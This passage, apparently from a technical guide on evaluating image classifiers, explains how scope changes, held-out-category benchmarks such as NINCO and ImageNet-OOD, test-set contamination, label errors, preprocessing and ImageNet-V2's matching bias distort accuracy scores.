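Nine crashes can't show how often FSD fails in fog, because nobody has counted the foggy drives that ended safely. The number may also be too low, as Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 requests. The questions about the system's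 limits and about the public claims kept their August deadline.

### Redrawing scope after the results

A developer can raise a bad score by declaring, after seeing the results, that the hard inputs were never in scope. Poor performance at night lowered the wildlife classifier's score to 81%. If its developers now decide that it was only meant for daytime, the score rises to 90%, but the model is still just as bad at night, when the park continues to run its cameras.

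Narrowing the scope of a test can raise a model's score even when no condition is harder than another. Suppose a test has 20 conditions with 50 photographs each, and the model's true accuracy is 90% on each condition. Some conditions will look worse by chance. If the developers drop the five with the lowest scores, the score on the other 15 will be nearly 92% on average. The developers will probably also have a plausible explanation of why each dropped condition was unfair.

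Narrowing the scope is sometimes the right decision. EASA suggests that developers find the regions of the ODD where errors cluster and consider limiting use there, and Hodge and colleagues also allow developers to redefine the requirements when a model fails its tests. This is honest if the restriction applies to the product as well as the score. The park would have to switch the classifier off at night or send the night photographs to a ranger, and tell everyone who uses the counts. The developers should also keep the 81% on record as the result for the original scope, and test the model on fresh photographs for the new scope, since they used the old ones to choose it.

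The system or its users must also be able to tell whether an input falls within the new boundary before they know the answer. They can do this for "photographs taken after sunset" because the cameras record the time. "Photographs too unclear for the model" is a usable category only if somebody can identify them without first seeing which ones the model got wrong.

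## Building tests from held-out categories

Under the park's test plan, the system should abstain when a photograph shows an animal that isn't on its list. Testing this takes many photographs of such animals. Evaluators often get them by keeping some categories out of training and using these held-out categories to stand in for unexpected ones. Researchers use the term open-set recognition for the task of identifying the categories a model was trained on and flagging everything else as unknown.

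A test like this measures how a system responds to unseen categories, but not how often they appear. Suppose the classifier gives a listed name to 40% of the held-out animals. If 100 of the park's 1,000 photographs show unlisted animals, the park can expect about 40 wrong names from them, but if only 10 do, it can expect about 4. The park therefore has to count the photographs of unlisted animals before it can attribute a bad score to them.

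### Designing the test

Suppose the park has labelled photographs of its ten animals and wants to know whether its training method produces a classifier that notices unfamiliar ones. It could build the test like this:

1. Choose the known categories. The park trains on seven of the ten animals and writes down what each label covers, for instance whether "deer" means every kind of deer.
2. Choose the unseen categories. The other three animals have to leave the training data completely, including photographs in which one of them stands behind a deer. They should also be missing from any earlier training, which is hard to guarantee for a model that has already learned from a large part of the web.
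3. Control how similar the two groups are. A held-out bobcat is hard to notice if the model knows the lynx, and easier if it knows only deer and birds.
4. Keep the image source constant. All ten animals should come from the same cameras, at similar times of day. If the held-out animals came from a tourist website, a detector could flag the pictures because they are sharp and well lit, whatever animal they show.
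5. Inspect the images. Someone has to check the held-out photographs for animals that the model knows, because a model that names the deer in the background isn't wrong.
6. Repeat the test with other splits. There are 120 ways to choose three animals out of ten, and a single choice may be unusually easy or hard.

Small research benchmarks follow much the same plan. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangements. With CIFAR-10, researchers train on six of the ten categories and hold out four. With TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-category version of ImageNet, they train on 20 and hold out 180. They average the results over five random splits. On TinyImageNet, a standard classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across the five splits, presumably because some sets of 20 categories are easier to tell apart than others.

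The model in the park's test was trained on only seven animals, though, while the one the park will deploy is trained on all ten. The result is evidence about the training method, and the deployed model may behave somewhat differently. To test that model directly, the park has to find photographs of other animals elsewhere. Researchers who work with ImageNet usually have to find outside images too, because they test classifiers already trained on all 1,000 categories. With outside images, it is much harder to keep the source constant and to be sure that the images contain nothing from the training categories.

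### Random splits and the Semantic Shift Benchmark

Choosing the held-out categories at random leaves their similarity to the training categories to chance, and it can leave the reason for a good result unclear. In one common test, the model learns four CIFAR-10 categories, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and must then flag images from categories in the related CIFAR-100 dataset, such as bee, porcupine and baby. Vaze and colleagues point out that a model could pass by reacting to simple differences in how the images look, without having learned anything about what distinguishes one kind of object from another.

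The Semantic Shift Benchmark sorts unseen categories by how much they have in common with the known ones. It has one large test based on ImageNet and three narrower ones on birds, cars and aircraft.

The ImageNet test uses WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. In WordNet an elephant is a placental, which is a mammal, which is a vertebrate. ImageNet's 1,000 categories come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 21,000 categories are all WordNet entries. The distance between two categories is the length of the path between them in the hierarchy. For each candidate category *u*, Vaze and colleagues added up its distances to all the known categories *k*:

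D(u) = Σₖ d(u, k)

They sorted the candidates by this total and picked 1,000 relatively close categories as a "Hard" set and 1,000 distant ones as an "Easy" set.

Adding up an unseen category's distances to all the known categories can hide one very close neighbour. Suppose one unseen category is 2 steps from one known category and 20 steps from the other 999, for a total of 19,982. Another is 12 steps from all 1,000, for a total of 12,000. The first counts as much more distant, even though it is only 2 steps from a known category.

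The bird test avoids this by looking only at the most similar known category. Its images come from CUB, a collection of 200 bird species labelled by people for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species gets a list of how often each attribute appears in its photographs. Vaze and colleagues scale every list to length 1, then calculate the similarity between two species by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With only two attributes, a species with the list (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to one with (0.6, 0.8), and of 0.6 to one with (0, 1). The model learns 100 species, and the other 100 fall into Easy, Medium and Hard groups according to their highest similarity to any known species.

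The car and aircraft tests rely on names instead. A "Hard" car has the same make, model and body type as a known car but comes from a different year. A "Hard" aircraft is a new variant from a known family, such as the Airbus A330-300 when the A330-200 is known. Vaze and colleagues concede that car names don't always reflect how alike the cars look.

| How the split is made | What it controls | Main weakness |
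|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing, but averaging over several splits evens out luck | Easy and hard cases are mixed together |
| By distance in WordNet | Similarity of meaning | Things that are close in meaning may look different, and the reverse |
| By shared attributes | Similarity of visible features | Somebody has to label the attributes |

The similarity of unseen categories to known ones affects detection far more than the number of unseen categories does. Vaze and colleagues scored each image by its highest logit, assuming that images of unseen categories produce lower ones. The AUROC for separating known from unseen categories fell from 0.883 on the Easy bird categories to 0.793 on the Medium and Hard ones combined. For aircraft it fell from 0.907 to 0.823, and for ImageNet from 0.787 to 0.728. When they drew unseen ImageNet categories at random and increased their number from 1,000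 to 10,000, the AUROC fell by only about 0.006.

*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still uses the benchmark and reports that its training method improves results by up to 4.7%. But the benchmark has a fixed split for each dataset, so it can't show how much a result depends on the choice of categories. For birds, Vaze and colleagues drew a million random combinations of known species and kept the one that made the unseen species hardest to spot. A score on that split therefore probably understates how well the model would do on a typical set of unfamiliar birds.

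Near categories, which resemble the training categories, are usually harder to detect than far ones. For a classifier of apes and bears, a meerkat is near and a house number is far. But far inputs aren't always easy to detect. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used its highest logit to detect images from other sources. The AUROC was 0.777 for the near images, which were CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 0.735 for random noise. A test therefore needs both near and far categories, with a separate score for each.

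### Better classifiers notice more unseen categories

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on their known categories also tended to be better at spotting unseen ones. Across three training methods and five small datasets, accuracy on the known categories had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for spotting unseen ones.

Some of that correlation may come from differences between the datasets. Accuracy and AUROC are both high on handwritten digits and lower on TinyImageNet, so they would correlate to some extent even if better training had no effect. Comparisons within one dataset are more convincing. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues kept the same small network and improved only its training, for instance by running it for longer and distorting the training pictures in more varied ways. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC from 0.696 to 0.830.

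Among ImageNet models with very different designs, the correlation was 0.88 for the Hard categories and 0.63 for the Easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link by how training changes the logits. As a network learns, it produces larger internal signals, and so larger logits, for pictures it can classify clearly than for ambiguous ones. Pictures of unseen categories tend to have smaller logits, as ambiguous pictures do, so better training widens the gap between their logits and those of clearly classified pictures.

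A poor result on held-out categories can mean that the classifier is weak in general, in which case ordinary improvements to training may help more than a special method for unknowns. Earlier papers compared their special methods with an ordinary classifier that scored only 0.577 on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues attribute that low score to training for just 30 passes through the data. With improved training, the ordinary classifier reached 0.830, and one of the strongest special methods rose from 0.782 to nearly the same score, 0.825. Scores for unseen categories should be reported alongside accuracy on known ones.

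### Where a category ends

All of this assumes that people can agree on which categories are unseen. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on a Labrador and a British Shorthair cat, then shown a poodle and a Sphynx cat. If the labels stand for breeds, both new animals belong to unseen categories, but if they stand for "dog" and "cat", neither does, and the classifier should label them as usual.

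A new breed of a known category is a sub-class shift, which is a kind of covariate shift. But the training pictures don't always show how broad the category is meant to be. If every picture labelled "dog" is of a Labrador, nothing in the data shows whether the label means "dog" or "Labrador".

The same problem arises higher up the hierarchy. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles. It may have learned to tell animals from vehicles instead, since that rule works just as well on its training data. Cats are not on the label list, but under the animal rule a cat is just an unusual member of the "dog" group, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag it.

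The choice can change a score considerably. Suppose the park tests its classifier on 400 photographs of supposedly unseen animals, of which 100 show mule deer. The system rejects the other 300 and labels every mule deer "deer". If the park meant "deer" to cover only white-tailed deer, the system wrongly accepted 25% of the unseen animals. If the park meant it to cover all deer, the system made no mistakes. Defining each label in writing before training settles how to score these photographs, although it doesn't give the model those definitions.

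Narrow datasets also provide clearer evidence of the intended boundary during training. Learning to separate 100 bird species gives a network plenty of evidence that species matters and that pose and background don't. Vaze and colleagues give this as their main reason for using birds, cars and aircraft.

For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues more strictly excluded unseen categories that a broader rule might cover. They found the point in WordNet where each pair of known categories meets, then widened each known category to the level just below such a meeting point. If the only known categories are "dog" and "vehicle", their paths meet very high in WordNet, so "dog" widens to include all animals and cats are excluded from the test. With 1,000 known categories, the paths often meet much lower. For example, ImageNet has both microwaves and toasters, so a classifier has to tell kitchen appliances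 apart, and a food processor can still count as unseen.

### Known objects in the unseen set

Even with clear boundaries, known objects can end up among the unseen ones. The effect of this contamination is easiest to see in a common measure of detectors. A detector accepts images that it judges to belong to a known category and rejects the rest. Evaluators set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known images, then report the share of unseen images it also accepts. This share is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR. "Positive" means accepted, so a lower FPR is better. If a detector accepts 950 of 1,000 known images and 200 of 1,000 unseen ones, its FPR is 20%.

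Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked the test sets that researchers commonly use as unseen data for ImageNet classifiers. They looked at 400 random images from each and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, leaving out unclear cases. Some of the results were very bad:

| Test set | Content | Images with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes such as cornfields and lagoons | 59.5% |
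| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, ImageNet Easy | ImageNet-21K categories far from the known ones | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, ImageNet Hard | ImageNet-21K categories close to the known ones | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs checked by people | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

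With 400 images, sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the high figures. The audit did not cover the bird, car and aircraft tests.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways that known objects end up in a test set of held-out categories. In categorical contamination, a held-out category is the same as a known one under another name, or is part of one. For example, Places has a "hayfield" category and ImageNet has "hay", and the largest group in Species is fungi, which largely coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom". Carefully comparing the lists of categories can catch these cases. In incidental contamination, the category is new but a picture also contains something known, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky or a plate beside a table knife. Finding these cases requires looking at the pictures themselves.

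The Easy half of the ImageNet test is more contaminated than the Hard half, even though its categories are supposed to be further from the known ones. This may be partly due to adding up distances to all 1,000 known categories, because an unseen category can have a large total and still nearly duplicate one of them.

### What contamination does to the scores

Let *c* be the share of contaminated images, *a* the share of those that the detector accepts, and *f* the share of truly unseen images that it accepts. The measured FPR is then

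FPR = c × a + (1 − c) × f

A detector that accepts 95% of known objects wherever they appear and rejects every truly unseen one has a real FPR of zero. On a test set with 57% contamination, like Species, its measured FPR is 0.57 × 0.95, or about 54%, even though all of those "false positives" are correct decisions.

Contamination can also rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose detector A accepts 95% of the contaminated images and only 10% of the unseen ones. Detector B often misses known objects in the background, so it accepts only 50% of the contaminated images, but it accepts 40% of the unseen ones. If 57% of the test images are contaminated, the measured FPR is 58% for A and 46% for B. B looks better, although it accepts four times as many unseen objects.

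Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example of this. One picture shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet category, with oranges in the background, which are. A strong network recognised the oranges and was confident enough for the detector to accept the picture, which counted as an error. A weaker network classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected it, which counted as a success.

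They also measured the effect by removing the contaminated images and scoring two detectors again. One uses the highest softmax probability. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the typical features of each known category. On Species, the FPR fell by 25.6 percentage points for the softmax detector and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contamination had therefore made both detectors look much worse than they were and hidden part of the difference between them. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained a known object.

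Contamination also lowers the AUROC. If contaminated images get the same range of scores as ordinary known images, a contaminated image will outscore a known one only half the time. With 57% contamination, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43, or about 0.72.

Real detectors don't always behave that way. For the Easy half of the ImageNet test, with 53.4% contamination, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.73, yet the classifier that Vaze and colleagues tested scored 0.787. It must have given many of the contaminated images lower scores than ordinary known ones, perhaps because the known object was small or half hidden. Correcting an old result therefore requires removing the contaminated images and running the test again, because the contamination rate alone isn't enough to calculate the correction.

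### How NINCO and ImageNet-OOD were built

Bitterwolf and colleagues responded to their own audit by building NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which contains 5,879 images in 64 categories. More than half of the categories come from Species, and the rest come from websites or from collections of food, household objects and scenes.

They first chose categories that no ImageNet label covers, even under a loose reading. For instance, they ruled out the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has an "orangutan" category, although the scientific name attached to it belongs only to the Bornean species. By contrast, a northern elephant seal doesn't count as a "sea lion" because it lacks a sea lion's external ears.

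They then inspected every image themselves. Nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind, so the screen showed a classifier's five best guesses beside each image as a reminder. They removed images that showed even part of a known object, doubtful cases, and images that didn't show the unseen category itself, such as photographs of animal tracks. They argue that software can't do this work, because a program that could reliably find every known object would already have solved the problem the test is meant to pose.

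The clean categories show where a detector is weak. In a comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the best detector had an average FPR of 27.5%, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions, and none of the California pitcher plants. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which people can easily tell from bagels. The researchers therefore recommend reporting every category separately, and they supply simple artificial images as an extra check. Another detector, with an average FPR of 32.6% on the photographs, accepted all 400 plain white images, which a broken or covered camera might produce.

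Yang and colleagues worried more about the source of the images. NINCO's pictures mostly come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from ImageNet's in framing, lighting or resolution, and a detector could react to those differences instead of to the new categories. ImageNet-OOD therefore takes all its images from ImageNet-21K, whose makers used the same collection method for the known categories. ImageNet-OOD contains 31,807 images in 637 categories, about 50 per category.

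The selection went roughly as follows:

1. They removed the 1,000 known categories and everything directly above or below them in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because it includes ice cream.
2. They removed the branch for living organisms, because WordNet handles it inconsistently. It doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore", so a picture of a cow could slip in as an unseen herbivore. This left 5,074 candidates.
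3. They kept only categories that share a direct parent with a known one, which left 2,874. Checking every candidate against every known category would have taken about five million comparisons. Comparing only these siblings took 13,831.
4. They looked at example images for each pair and chose 1,000 categories that people could tell apart from the known ones. A viola, for example, looks just like a violin unless the two are side by side.
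5. They dropped categories that a broader version of a known category might cover, as with the cat and the dog.
6. They examined the 1,000 remaining images that a network placed closest to ImageNet's own test images, and removed confusing pictures and whole categories. "Aqualung" went at this point because nearly every picture showed a scuba diver, which is a known category.

Yang and colleagues put the manual work at about 26 hours.

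### Clean categories or a constant source?

| | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,879 images, 64 categories | 31,807 images, 637 categories |
| Source | Mostly outside ImageNet | ImageNet-21K only |
| Inspection | Every image | Categories by example, then the 1,000 images closest to known ones |
| Animals | Many | No wild animals |
| Main risk | A detector may react to the source | Known objects may remain in the background |

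ImageNet-OOD probably contains some incidental contamination. Its categories include omelets, fried rice and French toast, which people usually photograph on plates, and "plate" is an ImageNet category. The rule used for NINCO would exclude such a picture, but the last check would catch it only if the whole picture looked very similar to a known one.

ImageNet-OOD doesn't keep the source of its images perfectly constant either. Hundreds of ImageNet's categories are animals, many photographed outdoors, while ImageNet-OOD consists largely of tools, food and other objects. A detector could therefore separate many of the pictures by their setting. The lack of animals also makes ImageNet-OOD a poor choice for testing a wildlife classifier.

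Still, some evidence suggests that the source of the images matters. One recent detector beat the simple softmax rule by 5.5 points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different collection, but fell 0.3 points behind it on ImageNet-OOD. The two sets also contain different categories, so the change of source may not explain the difference.

Clean categories matter more when the evaluator wants to know how many unseen objects a detector lets through, because every known object left in the test makes the count wrong. If the question is whether the detector is responding to new categories at all, a constant image source matters more. A developer who is able to retrain the model can get close to both by holding out categories from a single dataset and inspecting the images.

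When images of unseen categories have to come from another source, it helps to collect images of known categories from that source too. Suppose the park borrows photographs of unlisted animals from a neighbouring park that uses a different make of camera, and its own detector rejects 70% of them. The detector may be reacting to the camera rather than the animals, so the park should also borrow photographs of deer, bobcats and its other listed animals. If the detector rejects 65% of those as well, it is mostly reacting to the camera. If it rejects only 5%, as it does with the park's own photographs of these animals, the camera is an unlikely explanation, and the 70% is much better evidence that the detector can recognise an unfamiliar animal.

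## Finding faults in the test itself

A test set of supposedly unseen objects may contain known ones. Ordinary tests, in which every image should show something on the label list, have other faults. Most of these lower the score, so an evaluator can easily mistake them for model failure or a shift in the images. Overlap between training and test images, however, usually raises the score and hides model failure.

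| Fault | Example from the park | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The staff record a bobcat as a coyote | Lowers it, unless the model makes the same mistake |
| Several valid labels | A deer and a bird share a photograph labelled "deer", and the model answers "bird" | Lowers it |
| No possible answer | Only a blurred tail is visible | Lowers it |
| Different preprocessing | The test script crops the animal out of the picture | Lowers it |
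| Skewed selection | The staff send in only the photographs that puzzled them | Lowers it |
| Overlap with the training data | One frame of a burst is in the training set and the next is in the test set | Raises it |

### How many labels are wrong?

Researchers have rechecked ImageNet's validation set many times, and they still disagree about how many of its labels are wrong.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound for label errors. Their method, confident learning, uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many items, starting with those for which the model most strongly prefers a different label. Five crowd workers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample of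 the flagged items was checked. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted its label.

By this rule, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a large collection of sketches. For ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged labels, which is 5.83% of all labels in the validation set. They agreed on a different label for 1,428 of these images, decided that both the original and the alternative label applied to 597 and that neither applied to 293, and reached no majority on the rest. The 5.83% is a minimum, because nobody checked the images that the method didn't flag.

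*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had already tried to correct the whole validation set. Six models proposed labels for each image, and people accepted or rejected them. Recent classifiers showed substantially smaller gains on these new labels, known as ReaL, than on the original ones. The best recent models also matched the new labels better than the original labels did. Some apparent progress had therefore come from learning the habits of ImageNet's labellers. According to Guo, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong by ReaL. However, ReaL cannot include an object that none of the six models proposed.

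*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) presents ReImageNet, the most thorough attempt so far. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects in all 50,000 images, with suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet category. They also found that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, compared with 14.9% under ReaL.

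That last figure depends on how hard people look. The annotators began by marking every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so whether they were labelled depended on each annotator's patience. Volkov and colleagues therefore changed the rule to cover only objects that a viewer notices at once.

As of late 2026, ImageNet has no settled set of correct labels. Volkov and colleagues are still verifying theirs, and Guo found that for 14% of images, ReaL and ReImageNet disagree about whether the original label is right.

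How much this matters depends on the model. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. When a network has learned the labellers' habits, some of its wrong answers are marked correct until someone fixes the labels. Northcutt and colleagues similarly found that, on mislabelled images, larger ImageNet classifiers matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting ImageNet's errors didn't change the overall ranking of the models they tested, but they calculated that corrections could change the ranking in a test with more errors.

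### Auditing right answers as well as wrong ones

An evaluator with a bad score rarely has time to relabel everything. A smaller audit can still give a fair estimate, provided it includes some of the answers that the test marked right. The park's classifier got 810 of 1,000 photographs right and 190 wrong, so its audit might go like this:

1. Collect all 190 apparent mistakes. With a larger test, the park could start with the photographs that several strong models get wrong, since label errors are common there.
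2. Add a random sample of the photographs marked right, say one in five, which makes 162.
3. Shuffle the two groups together and hide the old labels and the model's answers.
4. Ask wildlife experts to write down every listed animal they can see, or "none", or "can't tell".
5. Rescore the model against the experts' answers, counting each sampled photograph five times because it stands for five.
6. Report a range, with the "can't tell" photographs counted first as wrong and then as right.

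Suppose the experts find that the model was right on 70 of the 190 apparent mistakes and wrong on 110, with 10 unclear. In the sample of 162 apparently correct answers, they find 6 that matched a wrong label and 2 that are unclear. Scaled up to all 810, that makes 30 wrong answers counted as correct and 10 unclear ones. The model's accuracy is therefore between 84% and 86%. If the park had checked only the apparent mistakes, it would have added 70 correct answers, removed none and reported 88%.

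The estimate of 30 rests on only six photographs, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 65. A larger sample would narrow that range.

Medical researchers encounter the same bias when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. In discrepancy analysis, they run a third test only on the patients for whom the first two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against this method because it produces biased estimates. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a more careful use of a third test, which matched the new test in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers didn't reclassify any result, partly because they had retested only the disagreements.

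The best-known review of ImageNet mistakes has this bias. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) started from the labels in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), for which experts had judged the answers of 70 models and accepted every valid one. On 20,000 images with these labels, a large network still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed all 676 and cleared 298 (44%), because the network was right, the label was faulty or the case was unclear. One network in the review had answered "bagel" for a picture labelled "dough".

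That raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The new figure is probably a little too high, because the panel could see the network's answers, and Vasudevan and colleagues concede that they never reviewed images on which every model repeated a wrong label. The review is more reliable on the 378 remaining mistakes. The panel called 41% of them major, meaning obvious to anyone who understands the categories. In 14%, the object belonged to none of the test's categories and the network gave it the name of a similar one, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla.

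Guo's results show how large the bias can be. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that one model failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops, and about half of them come from ImageNet. In that half, 32% of the images with a clear verdict have no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo rescored the best of 103 models in two ways. Adding the newly found labels while keeping the old ones raised its accuracy by 8 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the images that show an ImageNet object, accepting only labels for objects in the picture raised it by 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The stricter rule rejected 13% of the answers originally marked right, because they named objects that weren't there.

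Unclear images can make the possible range for the share of wrong labels very wide. One person labelled 200 images from ImageNet-A, another benchmark of hard pictures, for Guo without seeing any model's answer. The annotator marked 60 images unclear and found wrong labels on 14 of the other 140. That is 10% of the decided images, but anywhere from 7% to 37% of all 200, depending on how many of the unclear images are mislabelled. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, together caught only one of the 14 errors. On hard images from ImageNet itself they caught 68%, so an AI audit needs to be checked against human labels on the same kind of picture.

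### Preprocessing and framing

A model can fail on pictures it could otherwise handle if the test script resizes them, crops them or rescales their colours differently from the training script.

The simplest check is to run the model on a standard test and compare the result with its published accuracy. Guo did this for 31 models and came within half a point every time. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that their version of one older method scored 17% below the published figure. A gap like that shows that something differs, but not whether it is the preprocessing. Even if the model passes, there may be a fault in how the new pictures are processed, because they may go through different software. To test this, the park could export some of its old validation photographs through the new cameras' software and score them again. If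 accuracy on the same photographs falls from 90% to 80%, the software is at fault.

Cropping alone can lower accuracy a lot. When Volkov and colleagues cut out the largest annotated object in each ImageNet picture and tested models on the crops, EVA-02 fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model from Google, dropped only about half as much. The researchers suggest that networks trained on whole ImageNet pictures aren't adapted to tight crops. The lost points are model failures if the finished product will also crop its pictures, but a test error if only the test does.

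### Test images in the training set

Wildlife cameras often take several photographs within a few seconds. If the developers divide the photographs at random, nearly identical frames end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can do well on them by memorizing. If 20% of the test photographs have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the model gets all of those right but only 75% of the others, it scores 80% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75), although it would get only 75% on new photographs. The developers can avoid this by keeping all the photographs from each burst, or better still from each camera, in the same set.

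An evaluator can find overlap afterwards by looking up the training pictures most similar to each test picture. Vasudevan and colleagues did this with a network's internal features and found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images have exact copies in the training set. They also found many near copies, such as pictures from the same photo shoot, which are harder to detect.

The exact copies didn't inflate ImageNet scores, because every one had a different label in the training set. ImageNet's makers had apparently removed duplicates within each category but not between categories. When Vasudevan and colleagues retrained a standard network without the copies, its accuracy on the 797 copied test images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%. Its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%, since those images make up only 1.6% of the test.

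### ImageNet-V2

Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best. Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, to find out whether years of this practice had inflated scores on the original.

Recht and colleagues collected new pictures from Flickr, where the original pictures came from, that were uploaded at around the same time. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 pictures and picked out those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then matched the selection frequencies in the new set to those in the original. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they chose four of the ten new goldfish pictures from that range.

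Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images, by 11.8 points on average, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error is about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. Overfitting didn't seem to explain it either, because each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If later models had just adapted to the old test, their gains should have been smaller on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose the images with the highest selection frequencies instead, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

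It was puzzling that the images should be harder when their selection frequencies matched. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself:

1. Every picture has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would pick it. Ten workers give only a rough estimate.
2. ImageNet's makers had already filtered the original pictures for clarity. The new pool from Flickr was unfiltered, so it contained more doubtful pictures.
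3. Suppose eight of ten workers pick a picture. It may be a clear picture that did slightly worse than usual, or a doubtful one that got lucky. In a pool with more doubtful pictures, lucky ones are more common.
4. Matching pictures by their estimates therefore pairs clear originals with new pictures that are, on average, less clear.

Some invented numbers show how strong this can be. Suppose 90% of workers would pick a clear picture and 60% a doubtful one, and that 80% of the originals are clear but only 30% of the Flickr pool. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers pick a picture is 19.4% for a clear one and 12.1% for a doubtful one. Among originals with eight picks, the share of clear pictures is

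(0.8 × 0.194) / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) = 87%

The same calculation for the Flickr pool gives 41%. Both groups have an estimated selection frequency of 80%, but their true averages are about 86% and 72%.

Using more workers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues showed that when matching uses *n* workers, a share *n*/(*n* + *c*) of the new set has the intended selection frequencies and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. The constant *c* depends on how the true frequencies are spread. If *c* is 4, the share with the unfiltered pool's frequencies is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

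Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas the first measurement had put ImageNet-V2 slightly ahead. They also found signs of the bias in the original data, where matching with five workers instead of ten widened the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points.

To see how much of the drop this explained, they estimated each model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 as if its images were as clear as the originals:

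adjusted accuracy = Σ (accuracy on new images with frequency *s*) × (share of original images with frequency *s*)

With the new workers' estimates of *s*, the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some of the same bias remained, because even 40 workers give noisy estimates. After correcting for this noise with a statistical model, the estimated drop was 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

Several things could account for those 3.6 points. The analysis ignored the fact that some workers select more pictures than others. The original images had also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only one. A real shift in the images or overfitting could also contribute. After the correction, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so the evidence against overfitting is weaker than it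 first appeared.

The extra errors on ImageNet-V2 are real, and models do perform worse on less clear pictures. The fault is in the comparison, which failed to hold clarity constant as intended.

Images with several valid labels may also explain the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models and found drops of roughly 6 to 14 points under ordinary scoring. When any valid label counted as right, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. They attribute this to such images, which make up about 48% of ImageNet-V2 and 16% of the original set.

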